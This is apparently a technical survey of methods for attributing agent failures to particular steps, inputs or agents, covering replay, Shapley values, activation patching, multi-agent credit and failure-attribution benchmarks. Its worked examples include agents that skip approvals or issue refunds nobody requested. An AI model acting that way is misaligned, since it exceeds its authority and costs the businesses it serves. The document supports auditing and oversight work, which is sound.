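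$$\phi = \tfrac12\,(0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455.$$

Shah tested the tool on an artificial model with these probabilities and a third step that had no influence. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two lapses and about zero for the third step.

The other two methods divide the blame differently. If the analyst redraws the first decision and lets the agent continue, the agent also remakes the second decision, so the effect is the full 0.91. Redrawing only the second decision gives an effect of 0.70.

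| Method | Overlooking the deadline | Skipping the approval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw one step and run forward | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Change in expected outcome at each step | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

The point-of-commitment rule would select only the skipped approval. Under the step-by-step contributions, most of the blame also falls on it, but only because it came later. If the agent had skipped the approval before overlooking the deadline, the two contributions would swap. They correctly measure how the risk grew during the run, but an analyst who thinks equally likely and equally necessary lapses deserve equal blame should use the Shapley value.

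The Shapley value is also difficult to use with real agents, because it requires redrawing earlier actions while keeping later ones fixed. On replay, the agent might decide to refuse a refund but still call the refund tool because the analyst has fixed that call, a sequence the policy might never produce.

It also takes many runs. Shah's tool samples random orders in which to restore the actions and estimates the probability of failure for each set along the way. With 10 steps, each order has 11 sets, counting the one with no actions restored, so 50 orders and 8 continuations for each set require 11 × 50 × 8 = 4,400 runs.

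Shah checked the estimates only on artificial models with known answers, and the demonstrations used mocked tools, which return prepared replies. The tests show that the estimators recover the right numbers when the model of the run is correct, but not that the tool can find the cause of a failure in a real deployment. Shah also excludes tools with real side effects, such as issuing a refund to a customer, because those actions can't be repeated hundreds of times.

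### What happened with a real coding agent

He and colleagues applied replay to their file-finding coding agent. They chose 38 tasks and five evenly spaced points in each run, which gave 190 step effects to estimate. They planned eight continuations from each point, or 1,520 in total, but report 1,901 and don't explain the difference. The 1,901 continuations took 12.7 hours. Because the points were several steps apart, each estimate covers the effect of a short stretch of the run rather than a single step.

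About 5.3% of the effects were significant at the 5% level, which is roughly what chance alone would produce. None remained significant after a correction for testing many effects at once, even though the correction allowed up to 10% of reported findings to be false on average.

They did find that replays from the same point gave very different results on some tasks and the same result every time on others. Results near the top or bottom of the scale can't vary much, so He and colleagues first adjusted for that. The task then explained 64% of the differences in variability, compared with 19.6% when they shuffled the task labels. Tool type and step position explained almost nothing.

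They conclude that uncertainty about the outcome comes mainly from the task, and that running more replays probably wouldn't solve the problem. Conclusions about single steps need more evidence, though. The 64% describes how much replays from one point differ from one another, while a step's effect is the change in the average result from one point to the next. That effect could be real but too small to detect with eight continuations.

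By a rough calculation, a single real effect among 190 would have had to be about 0.46, on an outcome scale of 0 to 1, to survive the correction. Few steps are likely to change the expected share of correct files by that much. The variance among replays averaged 0.034, but half of the estimates showed no variation, so the variance in the other half averaged about 0.07. With eight continuations on each side of the comparison, the standard error of an effect is then about 0.13, and the correction requires an effect of about 3.5 standard errors.

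### What would make the effects easier to detect?

More continuations would help, but the number needed grows quickly as effects get smaller. With the same variance, detecting a change of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 260 continuations per point if the effect has to stand out among 190. At the speed He and colleagues report, that would take about 330 hours. If the analyst tests only one step, chosen in advance, about 110 continuations per point are enough. The analyst could therefore use a few replays to find a suspicious step and then test it with new replays. Reusing the replays that made the step look suspicious would exaggerate its effect.

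Forcing a different action can also make an effect much easier to detect. If the policy repeats its original action in 80% of redraws, and every alternative would change the expected outcome by 0.5, redrawing shows an average effect of 0.1. Forcing an alternative shows the full 0.5, which takes about one twenty-fifth as many continuations to detect. However, this measures the effect of what the agent could have done, not what it would typically have done.

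The choice of outcome measure matters too. He et al. scored each run by the share of correct files it found, which can reveal partial improvements that a pass-or-fail score would miss. With this measure, 98.6% of tasks had room for a change in score, compared with 73.2% under pass or fail. The tasks were still rather easy for this purpose, because the agent found all the necessary files in 94% of the full set of 499. No step can matter much if the agent succeeds almost regardless of what it does. Tasks that the agent completes about half the time would leave more room for a step to affect the outcome.

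Using the same random numbers in both sets of continuations could also reduce noise. If this gave paired outcomes a correlation of 0.8, one fifth as many continuations would be enough. Shah considers this hard with language models, because once the texts differ, the same random number may select an unrelated word.

An analyst can combine many runs to estimate the average effect of a type of step, such as skipping an approval. That average may be enough for a developer deciding what to fix, but a customer who wants an explanation of one refund needs to know the step's effect in that run.

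### Which input led to the action?

A single sentence among the thousands an agent read may have led to its action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a replay method that keeps everything before a decision fixed, edits only the text visible to the model, and compares the actions the model then takes. Rerunning the whole task would take more compute, and the results would be harder to interpret because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

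If the analyst has access to the model's probabilities, there may be no need to draw new actions at all. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide the history into components, such as a user's message, a tool's reply or a retrieved memory, and reveal them to the model one at a time. If $C_{\le i}$ is the history up to component $i$ and $a$ is the recorded action, the component's gain is

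$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i-1}).$$

In one of their examples, a support agent refunds a customer who only asked about a delayed parcel. Suppose the probability of a refund is 1% after the customer's question, 2% after the shipping record, and 60% after the agent retrieves a memory that past refunds earned high ratings. The gain in log probability is 0.69 for the shipping record and 3.40 for the memory, so the memory is the likely reason for the refund.

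To find the important sentence within a component, they calculate how much the log probability falls when they remove a sentence $s$, and how the log probability given only that sentence compares with the one given the full history up to that point. They add the two differences. The term for the full history cancels, leaving

$$\phi(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s).$$

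A sentence scores highly if it makes the action likely by itself and the remaining text does not. The method cuts off the history after the component being examined, so that a later thought such as "I will issue the refund" can't hide the sentence's influence by making the action likely on its own.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they constructed, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both as the agent and for the attribution. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have led to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The method's top sentence was correct 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time. These figures would fit 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the difference could easily be chance. People's judgment about what should have influenced the model is also a less direct test than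 deleting the sentence, letting the agent act again, and seeing whether it still issues the refund.

The right answer can also depend on which part of the action needs explaining. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight. A company rule and the customer's confirmation explain why it canceled, while an earlier message explains which reservation number it used. The paper's benchmark therefore pairs each action with a specific question, and human reviewers checked the source step for each of the 1,396 questions.

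Their method is for cases where the analyst can't access the agent's weights. It uses small open models in place of the agent's own model. For each question, the method writes an alternative action that leaves out the part in question, then has a small model choose between the real action and the alternative. Let $J$ be the strength of the model's preference for the real action and $e_i$ the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the model. The token's score is

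$$w_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1 \, \exp(R_i/\tau),$$

where $R_i$ measures how similar the token is to the question and $\tau$ determines how much that similarity counts. A token scores highly if a small change to it would change the preference a lot and it is relevant to the question. Adding up the scores within each step, with an adjustment for length, gives a ranking of the steps.

A system that combines three small models identified the correct source for 64.5% of the 1,041 test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that Liu and colleagues asked directly, scored 60.4%. Results varied greatly by question type.

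| What the question asks for | Three small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Company rule behind the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Earlier failure that led to the action | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Origin of a value used in the action | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Source of unsafe behavior | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the small models got the origin of a value wrong, they usually selected a later mention of the value. In one run, a tool's reply at step 12 supplied a customer's ZIP code, but the model selected step 17, where the agent used it again.

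Liu and colleagues also tested the gain measure from Qian and colleagues with each of the three small models. It ranked the correct source first for 26%, 7% and 0.1% of the questions, while removing one step at a time did so for 32% to 45%. The comparison puts the gain measure at a disadvantage, because the measure ignores the question and was not using the agent's own model. The results still suggest that the measure's good performance on eight constructed runs may not carry over to other settings.

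Neither set of scores helps much in identifying what distinguishes one policy from another. Liu and colleagues say that their method traces the visible record and does not establish causes inside the model that acted. In a further test, some small models ranked the sources better than the agent's own model did, even though their actions rarely matched the agent's. This makes sense if the task is to find where a reservation number came from, since the answer is the same for any model that reads the record. But finding out whether a rule in the prompt influenced the agent's policy requires removing the rule and running that policy again.

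### Replacing a robot's inputs while it acts

A changed input affects a robot's next movement, which changes what its cameras see afterward. An input may have a large effect on one movement but none on the task, because the robot corrects itself. A small early error may instead grow until the task fails. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) measured inputs by their effect on the task. They used 30 simulated robot tasks and a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into motor commands.

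The model received images from an external camera and a wrist camera, the robot's position, and a written instruction. Kim and Park divided one successful run of each task into three to six phases at points where the movements changed. They then replaced particular inputs in particular phases with an average image, an average position or a blank instruction. After each replacement, the simulation continued, and the new camera images reflected the robot's changed movements. They estimated a Shapley value for each combination of phase and input, with task success as the outcome. This used 128 random orders of the combinations per task, which required between about 1,700 and 3,200 simulated runs.

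The most important input changed from one phase to the next in 25 of the 30 tasks. For example, in the tasks that tested different goals, the instruction mattered most near the start, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later.

To test the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the one to five highest-ranked combinations and measured how much the success rate fell (the deletion score). They also kept only the highest-ranked combinations and measured how much success remained (the insertion score).

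| How the method ranks inputs | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value across all phases | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley value within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Loss of success from replacing one combination | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Both scores were clearly better than the scores from measuring only the immediate change in the action. This is good evidence that attribution for a robot should include the later effects of its movements. The advantage over simpler methods that also rerun the loop was less clear. Replacing one combination at a time did about as well on deletion but worse on insertion. Computing the Shapley value within each phase was not clearly worse on either test.

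Backup inputs can explain why replacing one combination at a time does badly on insertion. If either camera is enough for a movement, replacing only one has no effect, so neither gets any credit, even though the robot needs at least one of them. The Shapley value divides the credit between the two cameras, as it divided the blame between the two lapses.

Kim and Park found that in pairs of inputs they had identified as redundant, the later input made up for the loss of the earlier one in 81.3% of cases, averaged over tasks. In 62.5% of cases, it did so without bringing the robot back toward its original path. For these pairs, the average distance from that path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimeters. The robot often completed the task by another route, so an analyst who looked only at its path would have overestimated the harm from losing the earlier input.

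The 81.3% applies only to pairs that Kim and Park chose for their redundancy, which almost guarantees some compensation. Among pairs that seemed not to interact, the later input compensated in 18.8% of cases. Kim and Park tested only one model, in simulation, and based the phases on a single successful run of each task. The choice of replacement also matters, since the model may never have seen anything like an average image during training. When they used gray, blurred or noisy images instead, the rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82.

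### Changing the policy's internal activations

To find out which part of the policy responded to an input, researchers can intervene on its activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The standard method is activation patching, which *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies to robot policies. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "pick up the red cup" and "pick up the blue cup," and saves the activations. They then run the second input again with the activation at one layer $\ell$ replaced by its value from the first:

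$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M\bigl(a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{red}}\bigr) - M\bigl(a_\ell^{\text{blue}}\bigr).$$

Here $M$ measures the output, such as how close the movement is to the red cup. A large effect means the activation carries information the policy uses to choose its target. Each layer and position requires another run of the network, so a thorough search takes a lot of compute.

A model's activations can contain information that has little influence on its action. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test at one layer of a robot model, using 100 pairs of instructions that named different targets. Researchers could read the target from the model's activations. But when they replaced the activations with those for the other target, the action moved closer to the other target's action in only 37% of cases. The model might still use the information by combining it with information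 from other layers.

Patching a single decision leaves out what happens after the robot moves. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) patches whole runs by recording the activations from a successful run and copying them into another run at every time step, while the robot keeps moving through its own surroundings. The researchers varied how many layers they copied, from one to all. If they copied every layer, the robot would largely repeat the recorded movements regardless of its camera input. That would effectively cut the feedback loop, so copying one layer at a time is more informative about how the policy uses new observations.

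Steering is a gentler intervention that shifts activations in a chosen direction, such as toward those typical of slower movements. A shift at one step resembles forcing an action, while a shift at every step resembles installing a different policy. Because a fixed shift can interfere with the task, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a controller that adjusts the shift as the robot moves. With a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the robot's success stayed above that of the unmodified policy. However, the controller has to be trained separately for each task. It also complicates attribution because it reacts to the run, which makes it a second policy in the loop.

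The loop can also make activations misleading evidence of what caused an outcome. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) finds that activations in successful steered runs stayed close to those of ordinary successful runs, while activations in failed steered runs often drifted back toward those of ordinary failures. The paper takes this as confirmation that these activations are linked to carrying out the task, but a robot that has already grasped the cup sees much the same images as in any successful run, so its activations would look similar even if they had not caused the success. Comparing success rates with and without steering, from the same starting positions, avoids this problem.

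*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) identifies a direction in a navigation model's activations that makes the model reason in words before moving. In tests with altered images, steering the activations in this direction made the model reason in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the steering strength, while random directions did so in about 3% or fewer. In more than 40 trials with a real robot, steering raised the success rate from 37.2% to 74.4%.

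However, the researchers steered the robot only after an operator saw it fail by going the wrong way or getting stuck in a loop. The steered system therefore kept every success of the unmodified one and got another chance at the failures. The random directions are a good control for whether steering produces reasoning, but they don't show how many robots would have recovered with a second chance alone. To measure that, the researchers could have let the unmodified policy continue from the positions where it had failed.

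## How is responsibility divided when several agents act together?

Two support agents, one for billing and one for shipping, may read the same complaint about a late parcel at the same moment and each decide whether to send the customer a voucher. Neither agent can see the other's decision, so neither decision causes the other, but whether the customer stays depends on both. Each action has its own equation, and the two equations contain the same state:

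$$A_t = g_A(S_t, Z^A_t), \qquad B_t = g_B(S_t, Z^B_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = g_S(S_t, A_t, B_t, U_t).$$

The two actions can still be correlated in the logs. An angry message may lead both agents to send a voucher, and if the agents are copies of one policy, their shared weights make them act alike.

*Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) works out which decisions precede which from the information available to each decision maker, without using a clock. The predecessors of a decision are the smallest set of other decisions on which its information can depend. If the shipping agent had no way to learn about the billing agent's voucher, the decision to issue that voucher isn't a predecessor of the shipping agent's decision, even if the log dates it a second earlier. The earlier timestamp alone doesn't make it a cause.

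### Comparing one agent's choice with an alternative

Suppose the team gains 12 points for keeping the customer and loses 2 for each voucher, and one voucher is enough to keep the customer. The table gives the team's score.

| | Shipping agent sends | Shipping agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Billing agent sends | 8 | 10 |
| Billing agent waits | 10 | 0 |

If both agents learn from this score alone, each one's credit also reflects what the other did. With a hundred agents, the effect of any single choice would be hard to detect. Difference rewards, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, reduce this problem. Let $G$ be the team's score, $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $c_i$ a default action for agent $i$. The agent's reward is then

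$$D_i = G(s, a) - G\bigl(s, (a_{-i}, c_i)\bigr).$$

With waiting as the default, an agent that sends the only voucher gets 10 − 0 = 10, and the one that waits gets 0. If both send vouchers, each gets 8 − 10 = −2. The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so changing that action changes the agent's difference reward and the team's score by the same amount.

Difference rewards don't divide the team's score between the agents. When both agents send vouchers, the score is 8 but the difference rewards add up to −4. These rewards correctly reflect that either agent alone could have saved a voucher by waiting, but if both wait, the customer leaves.

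COMA, an algorithm that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the default action with the agent's own policy. During training, a central critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after the agents' joint action $a$. If every agent sees the full state, agent $i$'s advantage is

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid s)\, Q\bigl(s, (a_{-i}, a')\bigr).$$

Suppose the billing agent sends a voucher 60% of the time. When the shipping agent waits, the baseline is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the billing agent's advantage is 4 for sending and −6 for waiting. When the shipping agent sends, the baseline is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8, so the billing agent's advantage is −0.8 for sending and 1.2 for waiting.

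COMA's baseline doesn't depend on the action taken, so it leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. The advantages are only as accurate as the critic, which has to predict the results of joint actions the team may rarely have tried. COMA, like any method that compares an action with the agent's own policy, gives an advantage of zero to an agent that always does the same thing.

### When either agent alone is enough

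Suppose two agents review a wrongful refund at the same time, one approval is enough to send the money, and both approve. The refund would still have gone out if only one of them had refused, so a test that changes one agent at a time assigns zero blame to both. Difference rewards and COMA give the same result, as does redrawing one agent's action on replay. In the case of the refund that needed two lapses, such a test instead assigned the whole loss to each lapse.

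Redundancy also slows learning. If each agent approves 90% of the time, one agent's choice affects the outcome only in the 10% of cases where the other refuses. The learning signal is a tenth of what it would be if the other agent always refused. If both always approve, changing one agent's choice doesn't affect the outcome, so neither learns to refuse.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation handles redundancy by also considering changes to other variables. In the 2005 version, an event can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some other setting of those variables. The definition restricts which settings count, roughly to ensure that the event would still have produced the outcome in the same way. If the second agent had refused, the refund would have depended on the first agent's approval, so the first approval is a cause. The second is also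 a cause, for the same reason.

Halpern's 2015 revision allows an analyst to hold other variables only at the values they actually had. An event $X = x$ then causes an outcome if there are an alternative value $x'$ and a set of variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that

$$do(X = x',\; W = w) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the outcome does not occur},$$

and no smaller part of $X = x$ would do. By this definition, neither approval is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause.

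Now suppose the payment system carries out the approval that arrives first and ignores the other. The model needs a variable for whether the system carried out each approval. In the actual run, it didn't carry out the later one. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the earlier approval, the refund doesn't happen, so the earlier approval is the cause, even though the refund would have been paid without it. A log that contains only the two approvals and the payment may not show whether the system ignored one of them.

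Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) add a number to the 2005 definition. If $k$ is the smallest number of other variables an analyst must change before the outcome depends on an agent's action, the agent's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

For the two redundant approvals, $k = 1$, so each agent's degree is ½. Chockler and Halpern also give election examples. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The table compares these degrees with the results of changing one agent at a time and with the Shapley value. The baseline reverses each approval and each vote for the winner, and leaves any losing votes unchanged.

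| Situation | Change one at a time | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals, either enough | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Two approvals, both needed | 1 each | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Vote won 11–0 | 0 each | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |
| Vote won 6–5 | 1 for each winning vote | 1 for each winning vote | 1/6 for each winning vote |

The degree of responsibility measures how close an agent came to being decisive, so the degrees need not sum to 1. A company that wants to divide the cost of a refund among its suppliers would need something like the Shapley value. The degree of responsibility also ignores how likely it was that the changes needed to make the agent decisive would occur. An agent has the same degree whether the other reviewer refuses half of such refunds or one in a thousand.

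Under both measures, a company can dilute responsibility by adding reviewers. If a hundred agents all approve and one approval is enough, each agent's degree of responsibility and Shapley value are both 1/100. But if all hundred run the same policy, replacing it with one that refuses changes every approval at once, so the policy's degree of responsibility is 1 in a model that represents it as a single variable.

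Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations an agent considered possible before acting. Suppose one reviewer believed there was an 80% chance that the other would refuse. Its degree of responsibility for approving would be 1 if the other refused and ½ if the other approved, so its degree of blame is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. Applying this to a learned policy requires an account of what the policy expected, which its outputs may not reveal.

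### Following an effect through later replies

COMA's critic averages over everything that happens after a joint action, including the other agents' responses, so it doesn't show how much of an action's effect depends on those responses. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the effect into one part that passes through the agents' later actions and another that passes through the environment.

Suppose one support agent denies a claim, a second agent then closes the ticket, and the customer leaves. If the first agent had apologized, the second would have offered a replacement. The table gives the chance that this customer would have stayed under each combination of replies.

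| | Second agent closes the ticket | Second agent offers a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First agent denies the claim | 0 (what happened) | 0.3 |
| First agent apologizes | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The total counterfactual effect of an apology is 0.9. To find the part that passes through the agents, the analyst keeps the first agent's denial but gives the second agent the reply it would have made after an apology. This raises the chance that the customer stays from 0 to 0.3, so the total agent-specific effect is 0.3. The analyst then starts from the case where the first agent apologizes and changes the apology back to a denial, keeping the second agent's reply fixed. This lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.3, a change of −0.6, which is the reverse state-specific effect.

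Let $y$ be the recorded outcome, $Y_a$ the outcome under the alternative action, and $Y_I$ the outcome when the original action stays but all later agents act as they would have after the alternative. Given the recorded run, the decomposition is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_a] - y}_{\text{total effect}} \;=\; \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_I] - y\bigr)}_{\text{through the agents}} \;-\; \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_I] - \mathbb{E}[Y_a]\bigr)}_{\text{reverse state-specific effect}}.$$

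In the example, 0.9 = 0.3 − (−0.6). The equation always holds, because $\mathbb{E}[Y_I]$ cancels.

The split depends on the order of the two changes, though. If an analyst first adds the apology while the second agent still closes the ticket, the chance rises to 0.2. Changing the second agent's reply then adds 0.7, so 78% of the effect passes through the second agent, compared with 33% before. The apology and the replacement offer work better together than separately, and Triantafyllou and colleagues' formula assigns this extra effect to the environment.

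### Overriding an AI system in sepsis treatment

In Triantafyllou and colleagues' sepsis simulator, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments in each round, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. In the failed case mentioned earlier, the clinician accepted a recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had instead overridden it and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the chance of success would have been an estimated 0.82 rather than 0.

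About 0.374 (45.6%) of this effect passes through how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterward. The other 0.446 (54.4%) comes from the direct influence on the patient's state. This split depends on the order of the changes, as in the apology example.

Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the agents' part of the effect by letting some agents respond as they would have after the override while the others repeat their recorded actions. They do this for every subset of agents and calculate Shapley values, attributing most of the agents' part to the AI system. They suggest that a clinician may be expected to foresee the direct effects on the patient but not the AI system's replies, especially after an update. The clinician would then receive 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it. This implies that 26.5% of the total effect passed through the AI system's later recommendations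 and 19.1% through the clinician's own later decisions.

The AI system's share, the remaining 26.5%, measures how much its later recommendations would have changed in response to the override, and how much this would have helped. This isn't necessarily its share of the blame. An AI system that gave the same bad recommendation whatever happened to the patient would get a share of zero, because the override wouldn't change its later actions. Blaming its policy requires comparing that policy with a different one.

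Triantafyllou and colleagues also divide the environment's part of the effect among the patient's states. Each state's score depends on how much the uncertainty about this part would fall if the analyst knew the chance events at that step. The state at step 13 received almost all of the credit. The scores show which state an analyst most needs to predict, so a state that passes on a large effect in a completely predictable way would get no credit.

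### Tests of the decomposition

Triantafyllou and colleagues' second environment is a grid in which a language model, the planner, instructs two actors to pick up and deliver objects. They forced one actor to disobey by taking a green object instead of a pink one. The planner responded by telling that actor to deliver the object to the green location. The other actor behaved as before.

The method assigned the whole agent-specific effect to the disobedient actor. The other actor got zero because it didn't respond, and the planner got zero because it can't affect the grid directly. The planner's zero is questionable as a measure of responsibility, because the planner gave the new instruction that the disobedient actor carried out. By the same logic, an agent that assigns tasks to other agents would never get a share, even if its instructions caused the failure.

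They also generated 600 failed sepsis treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions with an estimated effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects through the clinician and the AI system didn't add up to the combined effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%. The Shapley values did add up to it, as they must by definition. As the simulated clinician's trust in the AI system increased, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation. This helps check that the method works as intended, but they had no independent measure of the right shares to compare its results with.

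The calculations assume that the noise variables are independent and satisfy noise monotonicity, which no data can test. They also assume that each agent's policy depends only on the current state, which for language model agents would have to include every agent's private context. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that real systems often violate such causal assumptions. They suggest reporting a range of possible effects instead, although the shares might then not add up to the total. The calculations also require a lot of computing when there are many agents or the runs are long.

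### Reading responsibility from logs

Investigators often have only the logs. METR, which evaluates AI models, had to work out responsibility from logs in its August 2026 investigation of about 1,200 interacting agents.

Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests how well language models can read the log of a failed run and identify the agent responsible and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one where correcting the agent's mistake would have made the run succeed. However, *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the human annotators chose these steps by reading the logs, without rerunning anything.

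The benchmark has 126 logs from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled and 58 from a hand-designed team. In the original paper, the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over tests with and without access to the task's correct answer.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares failure-attribution methods that don't use the correct answer. The paper's method traces how errors spread through the log, looks for loops in which agents make no progress, and selects up to four candidate steps. GPT-4o then judges whether repairing each step would have prevented the failure. CHIEF, an earlier method, ranks candidate errors using a causal graph of the log.

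| Method | Algorithm-generated: agent | Step | Hand-crafted: agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Show a model the whole log | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| Show a model one step at a time | 28.3% | 17.8% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| CHIEF | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

On the algorithm-generated logs, both simple prompting methods were worse than chance at finding the step. The newer methods are clearly better, but the lead over CHIEF is small. On the hand-crafted logs, it is two more correct answers out of 58, which could easily be luck. The table may also understate the results of other work. *FALAT* (2026) reports a step accuracy of 46.0% on the algorithm-generated logs with its best configuration, while Liao and colleagues list it at 38.0%.

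Newer language models do about as well without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several models directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the algorithm-generated logs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the hand-crafted ones. Opus 5 was best at naming the agent in the hand-crafted logs, at 82.1%. These results aren't directly comparable with the table, because the percentages correspond to 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted logs, about half of each set. Zheng and colleagues also don't say whether the models were given the correct answers.

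Zheng and colleagues think language models' activations contain more information about the decisive step than their answers do. With Qwen 7B, a small model, the best prompt found the right step in 14.3% of the algorithm-generated logs, while a simple classifier trained on the model's activations found it in 47.6%. But part of this gap may arise because the classifier had learned from labeled examples which steps the annotators count as decisive, while the prompted model had to infer their standard.

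### When there is no single decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show how much the standard can matter, using single agents that handle airline and retail requests. In one set of airline runs, a language model judge agreed with the label 41% of the time. Agreement rose to 85% when they told the judge that the decisive step is the point where the agent gives up, unless an earlier step made success impossible.

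They also used replay to look for the earliest action after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, contained such an action. In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. A rule that always names the last step, regardless of what happened in the run, was therefore right in 96% of one set of retail runs.

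Position matters much less in Who&When. Always naming the last step is right for 12% of the hand-crafted logs, and always naming the first is right for 16% of the algorithm-generated ones. The better methods must therefore be using other information in the logs. But their accuracy doesn't show that a single step was responsible for each failure. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, another collection of agent runs, 81% of 143 runs contain more than one annotated error, with an average of four per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly asks models to identify all the steps that contributed to a failure and explain what the agents should have done instead.

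Researchers can get more reliable labels by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, its developers exactly replayed the start of a successful run and then introduced an error. *ReCast* (2026), which uses these data, reports that the developers kept only errors that turned success into failure. The label therefore rests on an intervention, although changing other steps might also have changed the outcome.

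But planting an error can leave a clue to where it is. *Who&When Pro* includes runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that these runs contain no written reasoning after the planted error, so picking the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. A method that learned this shortcut could score almost perfectly and still be useless on failures that nobody planted.
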